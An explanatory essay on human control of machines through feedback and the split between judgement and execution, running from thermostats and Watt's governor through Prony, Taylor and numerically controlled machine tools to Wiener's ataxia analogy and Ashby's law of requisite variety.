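# Human control of autonomous machines through feedback and the division between judgement and execution

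## What are feedback, judgement and execution?

Human control of autonomous machines is the problem of ensuring that machines that act by themselves do what people want. The machine can be as simple as a heating system or a ship's autopilot, or it can be a weapon or an AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task through many steps with little instruction along the way. People had two answers to this problem long before computers. One is feedback, in which somebody sees what the machine does and corrects it. The other is a division of work, in which people judge what should be done and machines carry it out.

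The general theory of feedback is called cybernetics. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, formed the word from the Greek for steersman and applied it to control and communication in animals and machines. He meant it partly as a tribute to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, whose *On Governors* (1868) he considered the first significant paper on feedback mechanisms. "Governor" comes from the same Greek word by way of Latin. Wiener also had in mind the steering engines of ships, which were among the earliest and best-developed feedback machines. The word had earlier uses that he did not know about. Asaro points out in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that Plato used a form of it for the science of piloting, and the French physicist Ampère used another for the science of government.

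### A heating loop, part by part

Feedback is information about the results of an action, used to correct the next action. A heating system with a thermostat is a simple example. Its sensor, a thermometer, measures the room's temperature. A controller compares the reading with the set point, the value the system is meant to reach and keep, and turns the difference into a command for the heater, which warms the room. The room is also part of this feedback loop, because the thermometer measures its new temperature and the controller uses that reading for the next command.

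A closed loop uses feedback to correct itself, while an open loop acts without measuring the result. A heater on a timer is an open loop because it comes on at six in the morning whether the room is freezing or already warm.

Wiener calls the thermostat's feedback negative because it opposes what the system is already doing. If the room is warming past the set point, the thermostat turns down the heat. Positive feedback pushes the system further in the same direction. Bechhoefer, in the *Historical Introduction* to a textbook of control theory, gives the example of melting glaciers, which expose darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. Machine control relies mostly on negative feedback.

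Engineers were slow to see sensor, controller and heater as separate. According to Bechhoefer, until about 1900 the part of a regulator that did the measuring also had to do the moving. The most famous regulator of this kind is the centrifugal governor, which James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton fitted to their steam engines in the late 1780s. Two heavy balls hang from rods on either side of a shaft that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve a little. When a heavier load slows the engine, the balls drop and the valve opens. Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* traces the idea to Boulton's visit to the Albion Mill in London, where a whirling pendulum already controlled the gap between the millstones. Thomas Mead had essentially patented the device. Boulton and Watt tried to keep their version secret, but the first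 copy appeared in 1793.

### What feedback buys

Suppose a room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outdoors. Suppose also that its heater gives 900 watts for every degree by which the room falls short of a set point of 20°C. (Many house thermostats just switch the heater on and off. A heater whose output grows with the shortfall, an arrangement that engineers call proportional control, makes for easier sums.)

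The temperature stops changing when the heat coming in equals the heat going out. With T for the temperature of the room and E for the temperature outdoors, that means:

900 × (20 − T) = 100 × (T − E)

18,000 + 100 × E = 1,000 × T

T = 18 + E/10

When the outside temperature drops from 0°C to −10°C, the room settles at 17°C instead of 18°C, with the heater giving 2,700 watts instead of 1,800.

If the heater has no feedback and runs at a fixed 1,800 watts, the balance becomes 1,800 = 100 × (T − E), so T = 18 + E. When it is 0°C outside, the two rooms are both at 18°C. At −10°C, the room with the fixed heater falls to 8°C.

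| Conditions | Room with feedback | Room with heater fixed at 1,800 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C outside | 18°C | 18°C |
| −10°C outside | 17°C | 8°C |
| 0°C outside, open window doubles the heat loss | 16.4°C | 9°C |

When a cold snap lowers the outdoor temperature from 0°C to −10°C, the room at 18°C loses 2,800 watts while the heater still supplies 1,800, so the room cools. At 17.5°C, the room is 2.5°C below the set point. The heater now supplies 2,250 watts and the room loses 2,750, so the gap has halved. At 17°C, the heater supplies as much heat as the room loses, and the room stops cooling.

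Feedback has cut the effect of the weather to a tenth, a figure that follows from the two numbers at the start. If the heater gives K watts per degree of shortfall and the room loses D watts per degree of difference from outdoors, the room's temperature changes by D/(K + D) times the change outdoors, which here is 100/1,000. Lund University's *Feedback* (2019), a lecture for engineering students, derives a formula of the same form for a steam engine, with speed replacing temperature and a changing load replacing the weather. By the lecture's equations, a controlled engine also settles faster than an uncontrolled one. The room would settle ten times faster with feedback.

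A better open loop could beat these figures in the cold snap. If the heater supplies 100 watts for each degree that a thermometer outside the house reads below 18°C, the room stays at exactly 18°C whatever the weather. Engineers call this feedforward. Bechhoefer notes that it can respond sooner than feedback, because it does not have to wait for an error, and that it cannot make a system unstable. But it copes only with the disturbances that its designer foresaw. When someone opens a window and doubles the heat loss, the outdoor reading does not change, so the heater keeps supplying 1,800 watts and the room drops to 9°C. The closed loop has no information about the window either, but the open window cools the room, and the heater responds to the room's temperature. Feedback makes up for what the designer did not know, which Bechhoefer calls the major reason for using it, and some would argue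 it is the only reason.

The room with feedback still never reaches 20°C, because a heater that responds in proportion to the shortfall gives no heat when there is no shortfall. Watt's governor had the same defect. Maxwell observed that engines with devices of this type still ran faster when given more driving power, though the speed rose much less than it would have without them. He agreed with the engineer Siemens that the devices should be called "moderators rather than governors".

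One remedy is a stronger response. At 9,900 watts per degree, the room would settle at 19.8°C in freezing weather. But heat takes time to reach the thermometer, so a strong correction to an out-of-date reading overshoots and triggers a strong correction the other way. Maxwell described a governor, built by Fleeming Jenkin, whose regulating power could be increased step by step until the mechanism broke into "a dancing motion". The other remedy is to keep increasing the heating for as long as any shortfall remains. Engineers call this integral action, and the Lund lecture shows that it removes the remaining error if the loop stays stable.

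### Who chose 20°C?

Feedback corrects departures from an aim, but the aim comes from outside the loop, usually from a person who sets a dial. A thermostat set to 20 will hold an empty house at that temperature all winter, and a better thermostat will only do so more exactly. Cornelius Drebbel, who died in 1633, built a furnace regulator that Bissell counts as the first independent European feedback system. It already had screws for changing the target temperature, which engineers now call the set point.

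Judgement is deciding what to aim at, what counts as success, and when to act, stop or change the aim. Execution is carrying out what somebody has decided, including the small corrections this takes. Execution can be busy and quite intricate, as when the thermostat alters the heater's output all day long. Judgement includes picking 20°C, deciding to turn the heating down before a holiday, and deciding that a thermometer in the hall is a good enough guide to the bedrooms.

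The heater's designer made some of the judgements, and the resident will never see them. By choosing a response of 900 watts per degree, the designer accepted that the room would be two degrees colder than the dial setting in freezing weather, which is a decision about what counts as success.

A dial that gives people full authority over the set point also doesn't guarantee that they are judging anything. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* used a year of radiator settings from 47 flats and found that 24.5% of the households rarely or never touched the controls. Other people use the dial but misunderstand it. Kempton (1986) interviewed Americans about their heating and estimated that between a quarter and a half of them thought of the thermostat as a valve, like a tap that gives more heat the further one opens it. With an ordinary on-off thermostat,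 a cold house warms no faster at a setting of 25°C than at 20°C; the heater just stays on longer. Kempton's estimate is old and rests on interviews, and he thought the valve theory might serve people well enough from day to day.

### Loops inside loops

Where the line between judgement and execution falls depends on the level at which one looks. In the earlier example, the room settled at 18°C with the dial set to 20. The resident feels cold, turns the dial up, waits, and turns it a little more, until the room reaches 20°C with the dial at about 22.2°C. The resident has closed a second loop around the first, using skin as the sensor, comparing the sensation with a wish to be comfortable, and acting by turning the dial. The output of this outer loop is the set point of the inner one.

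Such nesting is normal in machinery. Santoro's *Cascading Controllers* describes robots in which one control loop drives another. Bissell describes the same arrangement in the autopilot that Elmer Sperry developed for ships in the years before the First World War. An inner loop ran the electric motor that operated the steering engine, and an outer loop used a gyrocompass to keep the ship on its heading. Wiener finds the arrangement in the human body too. A person who picks up a pencil wills only that action and could not name the muscles involved. The nervous system uses feedback to close the remaining distance to the pencil, mostly without the person's awareness.

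Judgement at one level is therefore execution for the level above. If the resident is a caretaker whose landlord has asked for flats at 20°C, working out that the dial must be set to 22.2 is part of carrying out the landlord's instruction. The landlord may in turn be carrying out a housing rule. At sea, the autopilot holds the course the quartermaster has set, the quartermaster follows the route the captain has picked, and the captain heads for a port the owner wants to reach. The steersman that "cybernetics" is named after is in the middle of such a hierarchy, because he judges how to move the rudder in order to reach a destination someone else has chosen.

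The claim that people judge and machines execute is too vague unless it specifies the level of decision, and that level has been shifting for a long time. In a textbook on feedback, Åström and Murray (2006) described aerospace research that applied control methods to choosing a vehicle's operating mode and configuration. Human operators had always made those choices, and Åström and Murray wrote that the "boundary is moving". When a machine takes over such a choice, any remaining human judgement is at the level above it.

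### In the loop, on the loop and outside it

A person's position relative to a particular loop is a separate matter from who set the loop's aim. A person in the loop makes a decision that the machine has to wait for. Wiener's example is a railway signalman. The points and signals stay as they are until he pulls a lever. Frost can freeze the points and snow can bend a signal arm, so each sends its actual position back to the signal box, and the signalman acts on that information. Wiener calls him a "human link" in the chain of feedback, but adds that he is not entirely free, because interlocks between the levers prevent some of the more disastrous combinations.

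A person on the loop watches a machine that acts unless somebody stops it. A person outside the loop neither approves the machine's actions nor has a practical chance to stop them. The heating system could run in any of these ways. It could show a message that the room has cooled to 17°C and wait for the resident to press a button. It could adjust the heat by itself while the resident watches the display and can switch it off. Or it could run by itself in a locked basement cupboard that the resident can't open. The resident might have chosen the same set point, 20°C, in all three cases.

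Writers on control do not always keep to these distinctions. Bechhoefer calls the driver of a car the "human in the loop", meaning that the driver remains the ultimate controller even when electronics take over some tasks. Under the stricter definitions, the same driver has a different role in different control loops. With cruise control on and both hands on the wheel, the driver is in the steering loop, because the car turns only when the driver turns the wheel, and on the speed loop, because the car holds its speed until the driver brakes. In a skid, the antilock system releases and reapplies the brakes many times a second, and the driver is outside that loop. In what engineers call supervisory control, the machine closes its own fast loop while a person sets the goals and intervenes from time to time.

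## Where did the idea of separating judgement from execution come from?

One of the oldest arguments for dividing judgement from execution uses the steersman, the figure who gave cybernetics its name. In the first book of Aristotle's *Politics* (1999, in Benjamin Jowett's translation), a ship's pilot has two instruments, a lifeless rudder and a living look-out man. Aristotle counts the look-out as an instrument because he regards servants as instruments. In control theory terms, the look-out is the pilot's sensor, though unlike a thermometer he has to decide what is worth reporting.

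Aristotle, defending slavery, argued that whoever can foresee with the mind is by nature a master, and whoever can only carry out with the body what the master foresees is by nature a slave. He thought masters needed slaves because tools do not work by themselves. If a shuttle could weave and a plectrum could play the lyre with no hand to guide them, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", craftsmen would not need servants, nor masters slaves. He had to take his examples of such tools from legend, like the tripods of the god Hephaestus, which walked into the assembly of the gods on their own. In the twentieth century, Wiener again compared machines with slaves.

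The argument fails even on its own terms. Aristotle admits that nature often gives people bodies that do not match their souls, and that nobody can see a soul, so an owner cannot tell whether the person he owns is a natural slave. He reports that other thinkers called slavery unjust, a matter of law and force, and he agrees with them in part about captives taken in war. His slave also needs a mind, because the master only has to know what to order, while the slave has to know how to do the work, such as cooking. Masters who could afford a steward left even the ordering to him and spent their time on philosophy or politics, so the person with the most authority over the work knew the least about it.

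### Logarithms made like pins

Whereas Aristotle sorted people by what he took to be their nature, the French engineer Gaspard de Prony sorted tasks. In 1791 he became head of the national land survey, and the revolutionary government wanted new mathematical tables for the metric system, which divided the right angle decimally. Most were tables of logarithms, which let people multiply by adding. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, an 1824 address to the French Academy of Sciences, Prony recalled that he could not hope to live long enough to finish the tables with the known methods. Then he found Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop and opened it at the chapter on the division of labour, which describes a pin factory where each worker performs one small step. He decided to divide the work of calculating logarithms in the same way.

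He divided his staff into three sections. Four or five mathematicians chose the formulas and calculated some fundamental numbers. Seven or eight experienced calculators turned the formulas into starting numbers and filled in the top row of each large sheet. Seventy or eighty people, who only had to add, subtract and write legibly, filled in the other ninety-nine rows.

Addition was enough because of the method of differences. The formula x² + x + 41 is a simple example:

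| x | Value | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 10 | 2 |

Each new value is the sum of the value and the first difference in the row above, and each new first difference is the sum of the two differences in the row above. Somebody who receives the top row and these two rules can continue the table indefinitely without knowing that there is a formula. With logarithms, however, the differences never become exactly constant, so a long run of additions drifts away from the true values, and the second section had to supply new starting values for every sheet.

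According to Prony, each worker in the third section did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day, and their procedure produced about 99 per cent of some 2.3 million numbers. The workshop did every calculation twice as a check. Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the people with the most limited intelligence, whose existence he called "automatic".

The project was less tidy than the story now told about it. Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, dates the computing from 1793 to about mid-1796, longer than the two years Prony remembered, and notes that nobody printed the tables as planned. A 1795 report mentions only 15 computers (people who calculated), although the number may have varied. Roegel also found that the procedure was much more complex than in the legend. A great deal seems to have been left unspecified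 even for additions and subtractions, in which case whoever did the sums had to make those decisions.

### Babbage's inference and Daston's corrections

The English mathematician Charles Babbage thought that a machine could do the third section's work. In an 1822 letter to Sir Humphry Davy, the president of the Royal Society, he described a small engine he had built that could continue any table whose second differences are constant. It had made a table of x² + x + 41 while a friend wrote down the results. At first the friend wrote faster than the machine calculated, but once the numbers reached four figures the machine was at least as fast.

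Babbage wrote that with a larger engine, the second section could give its starting numbers to the machine instead of to the people below. If the machine also set the type for printing, a few superintendents could manage it. One or two mathematicians would be enough at the top, since the formulas already existed. He estimated that 84 of the 96 human calculators would no longer be needed.

Ten years later, in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*, Babbage argued that dividing work in this way lets an employer buy exactly as much skill as each step requires. A man who can earn eight or ten shillings a day tempering needles should not spend his time turning a wheel when somebody else will do it for sixpence, and an accomplished mathematician should not spend his time on simple sums.

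Prony's remark about his least intelligent workers impressed Babbage, who repeated it often. The remark is weak evidence because Prony gave no error counts. If it was true, some of the credit belongs to whoever made the work so simple. The historian Lorraine Daston (2017), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, argues that attention should go to the seven or eight people in the middle, who broke a difficult formula down into thousands of easy steps. They carried out the mathematicians' decisions and also decided what everybody below them would do.

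Daston's other correction is that calculating machines, once in use, required more detailed instructions. Babbage's engine never got beyond demonstrations, and reliable machines did not spread until the late nineteenth century. The office that calculated the *Nautical Almanac*, Britain's tables for navigation at sea, began to introduce them around 1930. Before that, its superintendent Leslie Comrie could tell one experienced man to "Do the Moon Transit" and send the result to the printer four or five months later. With the machines, six or seven people shared the same job and needed 100 to 120 different sets of instructions. Preparation took up 20 to 30 per cent of the whole calculation. The new methods were still at least a fifth cheaper, partly because the women who operated the machines were paid low wages.

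The operators also had to pay constant attention, even after their hands had learned the movements. Psychologists who studied French railway clerks in 1931 counted sixteen steps in each calculation on one type of machine. The head of accounting at one railway, though keen on efficiency, thought that nobody could punch cards for more than six and a half hours a day. Daston concludes that the machines moved the mental burden of calculation to other people rather than removing it. Somebody still had to turn the problem into steps, which she sees as a rehearsal for computer programming. Her evidence comes from machines that people had to feed number by number, and later computers need far less manual input.

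### Taylor's planning department

The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor wanted to reform machine shops where the workers mostly planned the work themselves, with the help of a foreman or two. In *Shop Management*, Taylor (1903) proposed giving the planning to a separate department, which would lay out every job at least a day ahead. For each operation, it would write an instruction card stating the method, the tools and the time allowed. The workers would send back daily written returns showing what they had done.

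The planners used the returns to lay out the next day's work, which made this a feedback loop. But the loop was slow, because a planner who read the returns in the evening couldn't do much about a tool that had gone blunt at ten that morning.

Taylor's first reason was cost. He wrote that, apart from timing the work, the planners would do almost nothing new. Highly paid mechanics were already doing the planning, with little training for it, while their machines stood still. He had watched men stop work to look for the foreman, then for the next job, then for a tool. His second reason was that workers deliberately held back their output, which he called "soldiering". When he was a machinist, the other men had threatened to throw him over the fence unless he slowed down to half speed.

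To support this, Taylor compared factories in one line of business. Three of the world's most successful companies had about one "non-producer", such as a clerk, foreman or draftsman, for every six or seven manual workers, while a notoriously badly managed competitor had one for every eleven. With only four companies, we can't tell whether planning made the three successful or whether their success let them hire more planners. Taylor also expected foremen to obey the planning room even when they were convinced that they knew a much better way. He was willing to lose some of the shop's knowledge, at least for a while, in return for obedience, though foremen could ask for a change in the rules later.

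Harry Braverman, a Marxist writer with long experience of industrial work, thought this obedience was the purpose of Taylor's system. Braverman (1974), in *The Degradation of Work in the Twentieth Century*, reduces the system to three principles. Managers collect the knowledge that workers have built up, keep it in the planning office, and use their monopoly on it to control each step of the work. He called the second principle the separation of conception from execution, rather than of mental from manual labour, because employers divide mental work in the same way. Prony's third section, for example, did mental work but had no part in conceiving it.

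Braverman argued that this separation transfers power to managers, because workers who do not understand a process cannot easily dispute how fast it should go. It also makes workers cheaper to employ, because almost anybody can follow an instruction card. Over time the craft decays and workers become interchangeable. Loss of skill can be measured, but Braverman inferred it mainly from what Taylor and other managers had set out to do.

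He did find that Taylor had admitted to his workers that in their place he would resist too, since under the piece-rate system they would have to work harder for no more money. This admission complicates Taylor's picture of soldiering. The men had considered the results of working faster and judged it not worth it. Taylor wanted to remove that judgement, among other things, from the shop.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

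In *Social Choice in Machine Design*, the historian David Noble (1979) describes a case that makes Braverman's argument easier to test, because engineers could choose between a machine that left judgement with the worker and one that moved it to an office. The case concerns machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts to shape. A machinist traditionally steered the tool with cranks and levers and got feedback through hands, ears and eyes. After the Second World War, engineers could build motors that followed a recorded signal precisely, but they still had to decide how to make the recording.

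One method was record-playback. A machinist made the first part by hand while the equipment recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape, and playing back the tape produced copies. The other was numerical control. A programmer in an office turned the drawing of the part into a mathematical description of the tool's path, and then into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions, so nobody had to make the first part by hand. The US military spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. The air force paid for more than a hundred of the machines in its contractors' factories, and record-playback almost disappeared.

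Noble's *Forces of Production* (2011, first published in 1984) describes how two General Electric engineers, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, demonstrated record-playback in 1947. The system was accurate to a thousandth of an inch, but visitors objected that it copied any error in the pattern it traced, relied on some two hundred electronic tubes, and could not make anything that a machinist could not already make. The last objection was serious for the air force, which was starting to want shapes that required the machine to move along five axes at once.

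But one visiting engineer also wanted a machine that would "do what I say, not what I do", and Noble argues that he meant management's control over workers as well as accuracy. A General Electric engineer told Noble that record-playback let the machinist control the speed, the number of cuts and the output, while numerical control gave that control to management, and asked, "why shouldn't we have control over it?" In 1946 General Electric had lost a bitter strike to a union whose leaders were mostly machinists.

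Noble's evidence about motives is weaker than his evidence about the machines. Much of it comes from interviews some thirty years after the events, and he intended the book as a contribution to the labour movement. He also reports the technical and financial reasons, and says he stresses control because other accounts leave it out. The air force's money and its need for five-axis parts might have decided the choice of system even if managers had not wanted control. Small workshops never got the chance to buy record-playback, so nobody knows how well it would have sold. The interviews do show that managers saw where decisions would be made under each system, and that some preferred one system because it put those decisions in the office.

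Managers did not get what they hoped for. Noble found that numerically controlled machines needed constant intervention, because tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes. Many companies put unskilled people on the machines and soon regretted it. Operators could also set the pace. In some shops they kept the speed dial at 70 or 80 per cent of the programmed rate, and managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130 per cent. Other managers locked the dials, and then had trouble getting usable parts. Noble thought Braverman had wrongly deduced what happened in the workshop from what managers intended.

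Bon and Bon-Rudin (1976), two other Marxists, made a similar complaint in *Toward a Critique of Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital*. They objected that Braverman blamed technology for divisions that employers and the market had imposed on it, and that he left no room for workers to act. Their argument is theoretical and offers no evidence from factories, but the operators who used the speed dial are a fair example of what they thought he had missed.

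Noble's critics thought that he, too, had made automation look worse for workers than it was. In 1984 The New York Review of Books printed a letter from B. Kuttner, the president of a tool-and-die company, who said he had never seen numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge. The machinist now planned the cutting as well as doing it, which Kuttner called "the opposite of deskilling". He added that about 90 per cent of the machines were in small job shops. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 per cent of the machines. But Fallows agreed that Noble had exaggerated the damage to skill. Kuttner was probably wrong about where most of the machines were, but may well have been right about the small shops he knew.

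### When the executor is a machine

A slave, a human computer and a machinist with an instruction card all understand something about the orders they carry out, so they can object, work slowly on purpose or quietly correct a mistake. Using a machine that runs from a tape removes the resistance, but also the correction, so if the programmer makes an error, the machine cuts the part wrong.

Somebody therefore had to supply the judgement that workers had been adding unasked. Programmers supplied part of it, which meant foreseeing in an office what a machinist would have noticed at the machine. The engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who developed numerical control had expected this to be easy. According to Noble, few of them had any machining experience, and they soon discovered that preparing the tapes was the main obstacle to making the system pay. Operators supplied the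 rest, and some of them learned to read the punched tape so that they could catch a programming error before the machine reached it.

Catching an error is of limited use if the operator isn't allowed to correct it. Noble compared two factories of about the same size, with similar products and the same types of computer-controlled machines. At General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, managers did not let operators edit the programs and often locked the controls. If a program failed during the evening or night shift, when the programmers had gone home, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning.

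At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, all the operators were trained in programming and routinely edited the programs. Noble warns that the factory was unusual even for Norway, because its powerful union had won a say over new technology. One of its programmers told him that he did not mind people tampering with his work, because the operator was the one who had to make the part. When the operators had finished a batch and were happy with the program, they pressed a button to produce a corrected tape. A programmer checked the tape and put it in the library for the next time someone needed the part.

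## What does a person need in order to steer a machine?

The operators at Kongsberg could correct a faulty program because they watched the machine cut the part, understood the program and had permission to change it. At Lynn, an operator who spotted the same fault was not allowed to correct it. The founders of cybernetics asked in general terms what a controller must be able to sense, how many different actions it must be able to take, and what it must know about the system it controls.

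### Nine men and a gun

Wiener came to these questions through anti-aircraft guns. During the Second World War he worked on a mathematical theory of prediction meant to make their fire more effective, as Steve Heims recounts in his introduction to Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). A shell takes many seconds to reach a high-flying bomber, so the gunner has to aim at where the bomber will be by then. Wiener's predictor would extend the aircraft's recent path using the statistics of earlier flights. A pilot under fire swerves, but the aircraft limits how sharply he can turn, and his corrections have some regularity. To predict the aircraft's path, Wiener had to treat the pilot as part of a feedback loop, someone who sees the plane leave its intended path and brings it back. The predictor never went into service, but the idea that one theory could cover both pilot and machine became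 the basis of cybernetics.

Engineers had been putting people into such loops for years. *Human Control and Autonomy in Cybernetic Systems* (2014) describes the T-6, an anti-aircraft system that the Sperry Gyroscope company built for the US Army. The army had asked for as little human intervention as possible, but the machine had nine operators, one for each variable in the calculation. The engineers called these men "manual servomechanisms" (a servomechanism is a motor that uses feedback to follow a signal). Automatic motors in fire-control systems of the time tended to overcorrect and swing back and forth, which a human operator could prevent. Even an unskilled person could also see that a reading was obviously wrong and ignore it.

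All nine men were in the loop, because the calculation could not proceed without them. But a man who keeps one number up to date is not steering the gun, because he doesn't choose the target and may not be able to tell from his own dial whether the shells are hitting anything.

### The patient who cannot stand

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that to avert a disaster, people need information as well as a way to change the machine's course. He wrote that "human action is a feedback action", and that we may lack the information that would lead us to act. He therefore rejected the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it.

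Wiener compared this with locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients lose the sense of where their limbs are. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be healthy. But if the muscles and tendons do not send signals about the body's position, the patient can't tell whether he is about to fall, and so can't stand up. Wiener concluded that ataxia can be as disabling as paralysis.

By this comparison, a supervisor whose off-switch is broken is paralysed, and one who has a working off-switch but does not know when to press it is ataxic. The first fault is much easier to find, because anybody can test a switch by pressing it. Testing the supervisor requires making the machine go wrong without warning and seeing whether he notices.

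Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner can stop production on any day, but he may go bankrupt from a vast stock of bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener gave two reasons why the information might not arrive in time. The machine may work faster than people can follow, and the people who build and run it may no longer understand how it reaches its conclusions. He had in mind checkers programs that adjusted the weight they gave to each feature of a position according to which games they had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it. The programmer could see every move and still not know what it was for, so seeing everything a machine does is not always enough to steer it.

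The analogy with ataxia shows that a supervisor needs both the power to stop a machine and the knowledge of when to stop it, and can lose either one while keeping the other. It is not evidence of how often supervisors are in this position.

### Eight winds and four corrections

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby treated the question of what a controller needs as a problem in arithmetic. He imagined a game between a source of disturbances and a regulator, his word for whatever counteracts them. The disturbance moves first. The regulator sees the move and chooses a response, and a fixed table determines the outcome.

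Suppose the wind turns a ship between 0 and 7 degrees to the right of its course, in whole degrees, and the steersman can correct by 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees to the left. The table shows how far off course the ship ends up, with negative numbers for errors to the left. The steersman's best choices are in bold.

| Drift caused by the wind | No correction | 2° correction | 4° correction | 6° correction |
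|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | **0°** | −2° | −4° | −6° |
| 1° | **1°** | −1° | −3° | −5° |
| 2° | 2° | **0°** | −2° | −4° |
| 3° | 3° | **1°** | −1° | −3° |
| 4° | 4° | 2° | **0°** | −2° |
| 5° | 5° | 3° | **1°** | −1° |
| 6° | 6° | 4° | 2° | **0°** |
| 7° | 7° | 5° | 3° | **1°** |

A steersman who has four possible corrections for eight possible winds can't get the ship exactly on course every time, however good he is. Each correction gives a different result for each wind, so it can put the ship exactly on course for only one wind. The four corrections can therefore do this for at most four winds, and the other four must lead to something else. The number of different outcomes is always at least the number of disturbances (winds) divided by the number of responses (corrections), which here is 8 ÷ 4 = 2.

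Ashby called the number of different possibilities "variety" and usually measured it in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number. Eight winds are 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and four corrections are 2 bits. Dividing eight by four becomes subtracting 2 bits from 3, which leaves at least 1 bit of variety, or two outcomes. Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he summed up as "variety can destroy variety", is that the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses.

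The steersman also has to see the wind before he chooses. Suppose his only instrument is a lamp that lights up when the drift is 4 degrees or more. He still has four corrections, but he can't tell a drift of 4 from a drift of 7, so he can use only two of them usefully. The best he can do is to correct by 2 degrees when the lamp is off and by 6 degrees when it is on, which leaves the ship anywhere from 2 degrees left of its course to 1 degree right of it. That is four outcomes, or 3 − 1 = 2 bits, which puts a number on the problem Wiener described in ataxia. As Ashby put it, a regulator can regulate no better than it can carry information.

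A steersman often learns about the wind only after it has turned the ship. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, called this error-controlled regulation and considered it "primitive" compared with what engineers call feedforward. Their example of feedforward is a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. Its skin senses the cold, and its brain temperature rises without falling first. The cow keeps error-controlled regulation in reserve, and a heating system also needs it for surprises such as an open window.

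### When the law does not apply

The law assumes that each response gives different outcomes for different disturbances, which is often not the case. A tortoise's shell turns many kinds of bite and blow into the same harmless bump without the tortoise having to do anything. Ashby contrasted it with a fencer without armour, who has to watch his opponent closely and answer each thrust with the right parry. If up to k disturbances can lead to the same outcome under a given response, the minimum number of outcomes falls by a factor of k. If a ship had a deep keel that made pairs of winds affect it in the same way, the same four corrections could hold it exactly on course.

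A controller does not always need as much variety as whatever disturbs it, as Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn point out in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*. People often cite the law in a stronger form that says it does. A bacterium looking for food and avoiding poison can only increase or decrease its random movement. It still gets by in a complicated environment because random movement is usually enough to take it somewhere better.

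An off-switch also violates the condition. Suppose a bottle machine can fail in eight ways and its supervisor has only a stop button. Pressing it produces the same result, a stopped machine, for all eight faults. That one response is enough if standing still is safe and the supervisor knows when to press, although the popular version of the law implies that he cannot cope. In an aircraft at 10,000 metres, stopping the engines is not a safe response to most faults, so the pilot needs a different response for each.

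The law also doesn't determine whether the outcomes are good. Suppose the steersman can correct by 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees. He can still reduce the outcomes to two, but only by holding the ship exactly on course in the four weaker winds and exactly 4 degrees off in the four stronger ones. If he instead corrects as much as he can each time, there are five outcomes, from 0 to 4 degrees off course, but the average error falls from 2 degrees to 1.25 if all eight winds are equally common. Most captains would prefer the second method, although the first regulates the ship better by Ashby's measure.

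### Does a controller need a model?

A checkers programmer who sees every move without understanding any of them seems to lack a mental model that would let him predict what the program is likely to do next. In 1970, Conant and Ashby offered a proof that a good regulator must have a model. They thought this made model-making necessary rather than optional, and gave the study of the brain a theoretical basis.

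Their setting resembles the game with the wind. The system being regulated can be in various states with fixed probabilities, the regulator responds, and the two together determine an outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out the outcomes are, and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

The proof considers a regulator that sometimes gives one response and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes. This regulator could lower the entropy by shifting towards the response whose outcome is already more common, so it isn't the best regulator. The best regulator can therefore mix responses in a given state only if they all lead to the same outcome, and it can then drop all but one of them without changing the result. This leaves a rule that gives one response for each state, and Conant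 and Ashby called a regulator that follows such a rule a model of the system.

The bold figures in the table above form such a rule: no correction for a drift of 0 or 1, a correction of 2 degrees for a drift of 2 or 3, and so on. A steersman who reads the corrections off a card beside the wheel satisfies the theorem, even if he knows nothing about wind or ships.

Conant and Ashby acknowledged that their proof covers only the simplest of the best regulators. Others may do equally well without being models, though they called those unnecessarily complex. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) conclude that Conant and Ashby's paper does not prove what its title claims. They add that researchers in artificial life have built many devices that do their tasks with no apparent model inside. John Wentworth, a researcher who tried to repair the theorem,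 considered the claim "simply false" if making a model has its usual meaning of reconstructing how a system works from information about it. Alfred Harwood (2024) quotes him in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*.

The critics have also proposed replacements. Virgo and colleagues call a controller good if there is a set of acceptable situations that it and its environment never leave once inside. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a controller as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as signals arrive. But these beliefs depend partly on the observer's interpretation, and they may be trivial, such as a belief that anything could be happening in the environment.

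In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth looks for conditions that would force a regulator to build a real model, and identifies limited memory as one. For example, a steersman might be able to study a chart in harbour but learn his destination only at sea. He can't memorise a separate list of turns for every possible voyage, so he does better to remember the coast and work out the turns from that.

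This suggests that whether a human supervisor needs a model of the machine depends on the job. If someone has foreseen all the faults that matter, a card listing the right responses is enough. A supervisor who has to deal with other faults needs some understanding of how the machine works. This seems right to me, though only for people, and the 1970 proof does not establish it.

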